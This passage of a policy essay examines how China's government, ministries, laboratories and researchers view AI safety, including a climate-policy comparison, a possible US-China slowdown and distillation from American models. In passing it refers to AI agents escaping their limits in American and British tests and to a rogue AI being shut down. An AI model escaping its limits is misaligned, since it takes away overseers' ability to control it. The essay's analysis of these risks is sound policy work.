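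The shortage of money comes partly from a political belief, though not one about AI, so the essay is only partly right to call the problem material rather than ideological. The Party wrote these laws because it wanted charities to provide services without setting their own political agendas.

Research survives if a state institution wants it or a customer will pay for it. State institutions want technical standards and tests of models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research. Companies pay for help with registration, and a small industry now provides it. Technical research at universities has also grown. Chinese scientists have surveyed ways of aligning AI with human intentions and built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

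Researchers in China find it harder to study questions that no ministry has raised. In the United States or Britain, a graduate can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that officials and companies ignore. Many familiar worries about AI began that way. In China, the same graduate would usually need a professor or a state laboratory to approve the subject, and might struggle to find one willing to support research on, say, whether China should stop building more capable models. China may therefore produce strong research on how to test AI but much less on whether to build it.

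### Two accounts of how official belief changes

Singer and Sheehan attribute changes in Chinese AI policy to the state of the economy and leaders' confidence in China's technology. Leaders loosen controls to encourage growth when they feel that China is behind, and tighten them when they feel that it is strong.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5 per cent a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
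| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong | Growth of 8.4 per cent in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 per cent in 2022 | Milder rules for generative AI |
| Since early 2025 | Strong again, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Wide adoption, with some tighter controls |

They say the two causes have pointed in opposite directions only since 2025, which makes Beijing's next moves hard to predict. But by their own account, the causes also conflicted in the first period, when the economy was growing well, leaders thought China was behind in AI, and the government wrote few rules. If that period is a guide, confidence in the technology matters more than growth, and controls should have tightened after 2025 despite the weak economy. To some extent they did, as the travel limits show. But officials also relaxed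 the limits on H200 chips in 2026, apparently because companies needed them. A theory in which confidence leads to control and weakness leads to a push for growth can explain both decisions afterwards, so neither decision tests it well.

The theory is also more about policy than belief, since a government might loosen its rules in a recession without changing its mind about how dangerous AI is.

*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) uses China's shift on climate change to consider how its officials might come to take AI risks seriously. China helped to found the UN's climate science panel in 1988 but resisted binding limits on its emissions for years. Its leaders argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should act first. Some Chinese commentators went further and alleged a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold back China's development. Chan thinks officials changed their minds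 after a four-year study by 12 government agencies, published in 2006, found that climate change already threatened China's own ecosystems and food supply. The five-year plan that began in 2011 made clean technology a core industry, and public denial of climate change faded. Chan concludes that Chinese officials could come to take large-scale AI risks seriously without believing that AGI is near, but only if they see the risks as a danger to China and don't see action on them as a foreign demand.

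The climate parallel fits the arguments of 2026 well. Chinese newspapers described Amodei's proposed slowdown as an American plan to contain China, much as earlier commentators had described limits on carbon. Zeng Yi placed the main duty to act on developed countries. Singer and colleagues argue, much as Chan does, that an accident with a Chinese model would probably worry Beijing more than one with a foreign model that ordinary Chinese people can't use.

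The comparison with climate change fits less well in other ways. Scientists could measure droughts and floods inside China, but the best-known cases of AI agents escaping their limits happened in American or British tests. Clean technology also gave China new exports and reduced its need for foreign oil, while safety tests offer no comparable benefit, except perhaps easier sales to cautious customers. China published its own climate assessment 18 years after joining the climate panel. If AI improves as fast as many of its developers expect, officials may have to decide with much less evidence and time.

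The climate case also shows that outsiders can miss a change of mind in China if they judge by official speeches. In 2007, a year after the assessment appeared, President Hu Jintao was still saying that developed countries should cut emissions first and that developing countries had to put growth first, even though views at home were changing. Chinese diplomats could likewise keep rejecting American proposals to slow AI after officials in Beijing had begun to fear the same dangers.

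Chan's best evidence that China sincerely cares about the climate is its effort to use less coal, which it has in abundance. A government that cared only about energy security would have kept burning it. The evidence isn't perfect, because burning less coal also cleans the air in Chinese cities. The nearest equivalent in AI would be for Beijing to hold back a competitive Chinese model because it had failed a test for loss of control. The decision would have to hurt the company and have no political or commercial motive.

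## Why treating China as one actor misleads

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes two opposite claims that people outside China often make about how the country sees AI. One is that Chinese people are optimistic about technology, and the Party dismisses warnings about AI as Western paranoia or a plan to hold China back. The other is that China has become seriously worried about AI, a claim that comes back once or twice a year when someone like Xi gives a speech on the subject. There is real evidence for both claims, but much of it comes from different people.

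Although China has a strong central authority, what one group there believes is little evidence of what another believes unless something connects them, such as an order, a payment or an argument that changed someone's mind. An observer who infers one group's beliefs from another's has to show that connection.

### Three faulty inferences

A common mistake is to infer state policy from a founder's ambition. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, for example, cited the AGI prediction of Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, as evidence of what the party-state believes.

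A scientist's signature on a statement doesn't show that the government agrees with it. Andrew Yao, a dean at a state university, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, but Xi didn't mention superintelligence in a keynote speech on controlling AI nine months later.

Observers can also go wrong by inferring what laboratories do from the wording of a government plan. In August 2025 the State Council told the country to concentrate on using AI, but by May 2026 DeepSeek's founder was reportedly telling investors that the company would put AGI research before commercial work.

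Qian describes a related error, which is to treat a few examples as typical. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. But Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yao Shunyu of Tencent both returned from the United States, which can make it look as if Chinese researchers in general are going home.

### Several races and several worries

The phrase "China's AI race" covers different activities. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, American companies focus on AGI, while Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products.

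Efficiency means getting more from scarce chips. One method is quantization, which stores a model's parameters as less precise numbers. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, but only 50 at 4 bits. Alibaba uses such methods for its Qwen models, and Moonshot has also applied them during training. The adoption race depends on free models such as Qwen, which Airbnb uses heavily for its customer service agent. The physical race includes robotaxis, humanoid robots and a phone from ByteDance and ZTE whose assistant can operate apps by itself. Companies in the same race can also hinder each other. Phones with such assistants, for example, have had trouble getting access to WeChat, which belongs to ByteDance's rival Tencent.

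Brookings is right that these races have different competitors and different causes, including American chip controls and Chinese industrial policy. But it names only Liang Wenfeng and Eddie Wu as exceptions to its claim that Chinese companies talk less about AGI, although the founders of Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot also aim to build it. Efficiency isn't really a separate race from AGI, since a lab that needs half the memory can build a larger model with the same chips. The essay also calls all this China's "fundamentally different bet", although no single person or office chose it.

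In *What the West Gets Wrong About AI Safety in China*, a 2026 *Financial Times* essay, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, writes that she often hears Western commentators say that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Communist Party. She agrees that censorship and Party control are central to Chinese regulation, but says that anyone who considers only state security will miss the variety of views in China.

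Some of Sacks's evidence concerns ordinary people's grievances. When Baidu introduced driverless taxis in Wuhan, taxi drivers protested, which caught the leadership's attention. Chinese courts have ruled for people who sued after losing their jobs to AI. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court held that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property. Sacks also cites a report from that month, linked to the Cyberspace Administration, that lists risks ranging from attacks on power and transport to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI.

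Her evidence refutes the claim that China cares only about protecting the Party. It does less to show that China has several independent actors, because a single government can worry about jobs, hospitals and superintelligence at once. The Wuhan case is the best evidence of independent actors, since Baidu and the drivers wanted opposite things and officials had to deal with both.

### Who would have to slow down

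The claim "China will not slow down" matters because Americans use it to argue against slowing down themselves. Thompson says he often hears that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't because China would have to slow down too, and China won't.

Suppose slowing down means taking longer to develop each more capable model, perhaps because of a limit on computing power or on using AI to do AI research. In China, this would involve at least the following groups.

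| Group | Part in a slowdown | What it now appears to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and the Politburo | Decide | AI should spread widely and stay under human control; no public position on an equal slowdown |
| Planning and industry ministries | Write and apply the rules | Faster adoption is the priority |
| Cyberspace Administration | Write the rules and check launches | Political content is the main risk, though loss of control is a growing one |
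| Company laboratories | Comply | They are behind and need to move faster |
| The military | Comply | AI will bring an advantage in war |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and similar institutes | Test models, if given the power | Safety should keep pace with capability |

Xi and the Politburo would have to make the decision. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, so officials would need to write new rules or give companies private instructions, as they did about Nvidia's chips. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, roughly divides the bureaucracy into a side that wants control, including the Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration, and a side that wants speed, including the planning and industry ministries, though the industry ministry also helped issue rules on labelling AI content. People who worry about the most advanced models have much less institutional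 power than either side.

The foreign ministry's hostile reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September doesn't settle what the leadership thinks about slowing AI development. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, point out that Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already said in June and July that safety might require a slower pace. Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but the government responded only after Amodei combined the idea with tighter chip controls and criticism of the Communist Party. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei also offered a fuller plan, but it suggests that officials objected mainly to what he said about China.

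Sheehan and Zhuang describe the wider technology and policy community as sceptical, with some people doubting Amodei's motives and others doubting that a slowdown would work. In private conversations, a few influential policy advisers said they were interested in slowing down as one response to new risks. These advisers are anonymous, so readers can't judge how much influence they have.

Other people might want less spending on AI, including fewer data centres, for reasons unrelated to losing control of superintelligence. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, describes a growing number of Chinese journalists, scholars and policy experts who think that AI is overhyped or that local governments are wasting resources on it.

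Companies would have to comply, and they have little reason to do so voluntarily. Lee says their most immediate worry is usually breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, which could endanger their business long before a catastrophe did. The armed forces would have to comply too. They made using AI and related technology in war a formal objective in 2019, and Lee finds little in their published doctrine to suggest that anyone there is arguing for restraint.

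A breach of an agreement to slow AI development would be hard to notice. The Cyberspace Administration puts political security first in its pre-launch checks, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), so it might know whether a chatbot discusses Tiananmen Square without knowing that the chatbot's maker has a much stronger model in the laboratory. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for severe risks but doesn't publish the results. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a paper presented at a 2025 workshop, proposes ways for the Chinese government to detect an AI emergency early. But a breach might not cause an emergency, so inspectors would also need to look at chips and training records. Foreigners might find out only when a company released a better model than the agreement should have allowed.

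### Where the predictions differ

Both ways of thinking about China lead to the same prediction for the next few months. Chinese companies will probably not slow down voluntarily, and the government will reject any plan meant to keep China behind. The predictions differ if American policy changes.

If American laboratories stopped improving their models for a year, someone who pictures China as one determined competitor would expect Chinese laboratories to keep improving theirs at the same speed. On that view, if the Chinese laboratories started seven months behind, they would finish the year five months ahead.

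That prediction leaves out how much Chinese laboratories learn from American ones. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of stronger American models (distillation), copy methods that others have proved, and buy training data after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The estimate relies partly on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and distillation seems to close about half of that gap.

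If American companies kept each new model private for another six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, so the American lead might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would probably shrink that lead but not eliminate it. These estimates rest on scarce evidence about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If they are roughly right, Chinese AI progress could slow without anyone in China deciding to slow it.

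The predictions also differ on how China would respond if Washington offered a slowdown on equal terms, without new chip controls. Someone who thinks China rejected slowing down in September would expect it to refuse again, but someone who separates the foreign ministry's complaint from the policy advisers' doubts would expect at least some officials to consider the offer, especially if each country could check that the other was complying.

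Even if Xi accepted, compliance would probably be uneven. Public launches would be the easiest to slow, because companies already have to file those models with the regulator. Officials would find it harder to monitor unreleased models or training on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The army might ask for an exemption. A foreign negotiator who assumed Xi's consent guaranteed compliance might not ask for the inspections needed to find these gaps.

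### When the single-actor model works

The case for treating China as one actor is still strong. Lee, who describes its competing bureaucracies in detail, says all of them ultimately answer to the same Party centre. The party-state has kept engineers from travelling and told companies which chips not to buy. Companies also take its rules seriously. Sacks found that some removed their AI agents from app stores altogether when a new regulation on companion chatbots came out in 2026. If the leadership wanted a slowdown, a founder's belief in AGI would not be enough to prevent one.

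Censorship also makes public disagreement harder to interpret. In his post about the AI race, the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu broke off a sentence about communism because he worried that it would not get past the censors. If the Party limits what people can publish, published opinions may differ only as much as it tolerates. People who disagree with policy may have no way to change it, so someone who only wants to predict policy could reasonably ignore them. But censorship can also hide disagreement, which makes the country look more united than it is. Sheehan and Zhuang learned from conversations, not from the state press, that the advisers were interested in slowing down.

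In a treaty or an emergency, one government acts for the whole country. Xi and Trump agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents without asking DeepSeek or Anthropic to sign. The government alone would also decide whether to force the shutdown that The Straits Times imagined for a rogue AI. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer says that a major security incident could turn the leadership against open-weight models, and that its conduct during COVID-19 suggests it would close itself off rather than share what had happened.

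Treating China as one actor therefore works well enough for decisions that the leadership makes itself and can easily enforce, such as whether to sign a treaty or let foreign chips into the country, and what to do in the first days of an emergency. It works badly for questions about how soon a Chinese company might build AGI, how carefully the company tests its models, or whether it would keep a promise that regulators can't check.

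Explaining some events requires treating China both as one actor and as several. In January 2026, the Chinese government ordered a block on Nvidia's H200 chips. Its partial retreat six months later is hard to explain without considering the companies that needed those chips to train their models.

### The same test for the United States

Americans are divided too. In September Amodei and Altman called for slower development, while President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", according to Lee. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a position between them, saying laboratories should answer for what they create but America must stay ahead of China.

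The American government has also changed its position on AI safety. According to a discussion in CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models, It’s About Compute*, the Trump administration showed little interest in AI safety in 2025. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, and the administration suppressed a model release on safety grounds. Voters added pressure that November, when opposition to data centres helped the Democrats in the midterm elections. Sacks said on the Sinica Podcast that the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, while Trump remains president.

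All three faulty inferences would mislead a Chinese official about the United States. Amodei's ambitions are not American policy, and the signatures of 1,000 employees don't commit the White House to anything. Trump's promise not to slow AI didn't show what laboratories were doing, since Amodei and Altman later said their companies had slowed their own work. Global Times made this kind of mistake when it reported that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China.

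The mistake can be useful to the people who make it. Sacks told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". An American company that opposes regulation benefits if people see China as united and reckless, and a Chinese newspaper can likewise use the idea of a united, hostile America to discredit a safety proposal.

The two countries are divided differently, though. American companies can publicly contradict the president, and voters can replace Congress. Chinese founders and scientists can disagree about AGI, but they cannot openly campaign against the Party's policy. Disagreement in China is therefore harder for outsiders to see, and it is likely to affect how officials and companies carry out a policy more often than whether the leadership adopts it.
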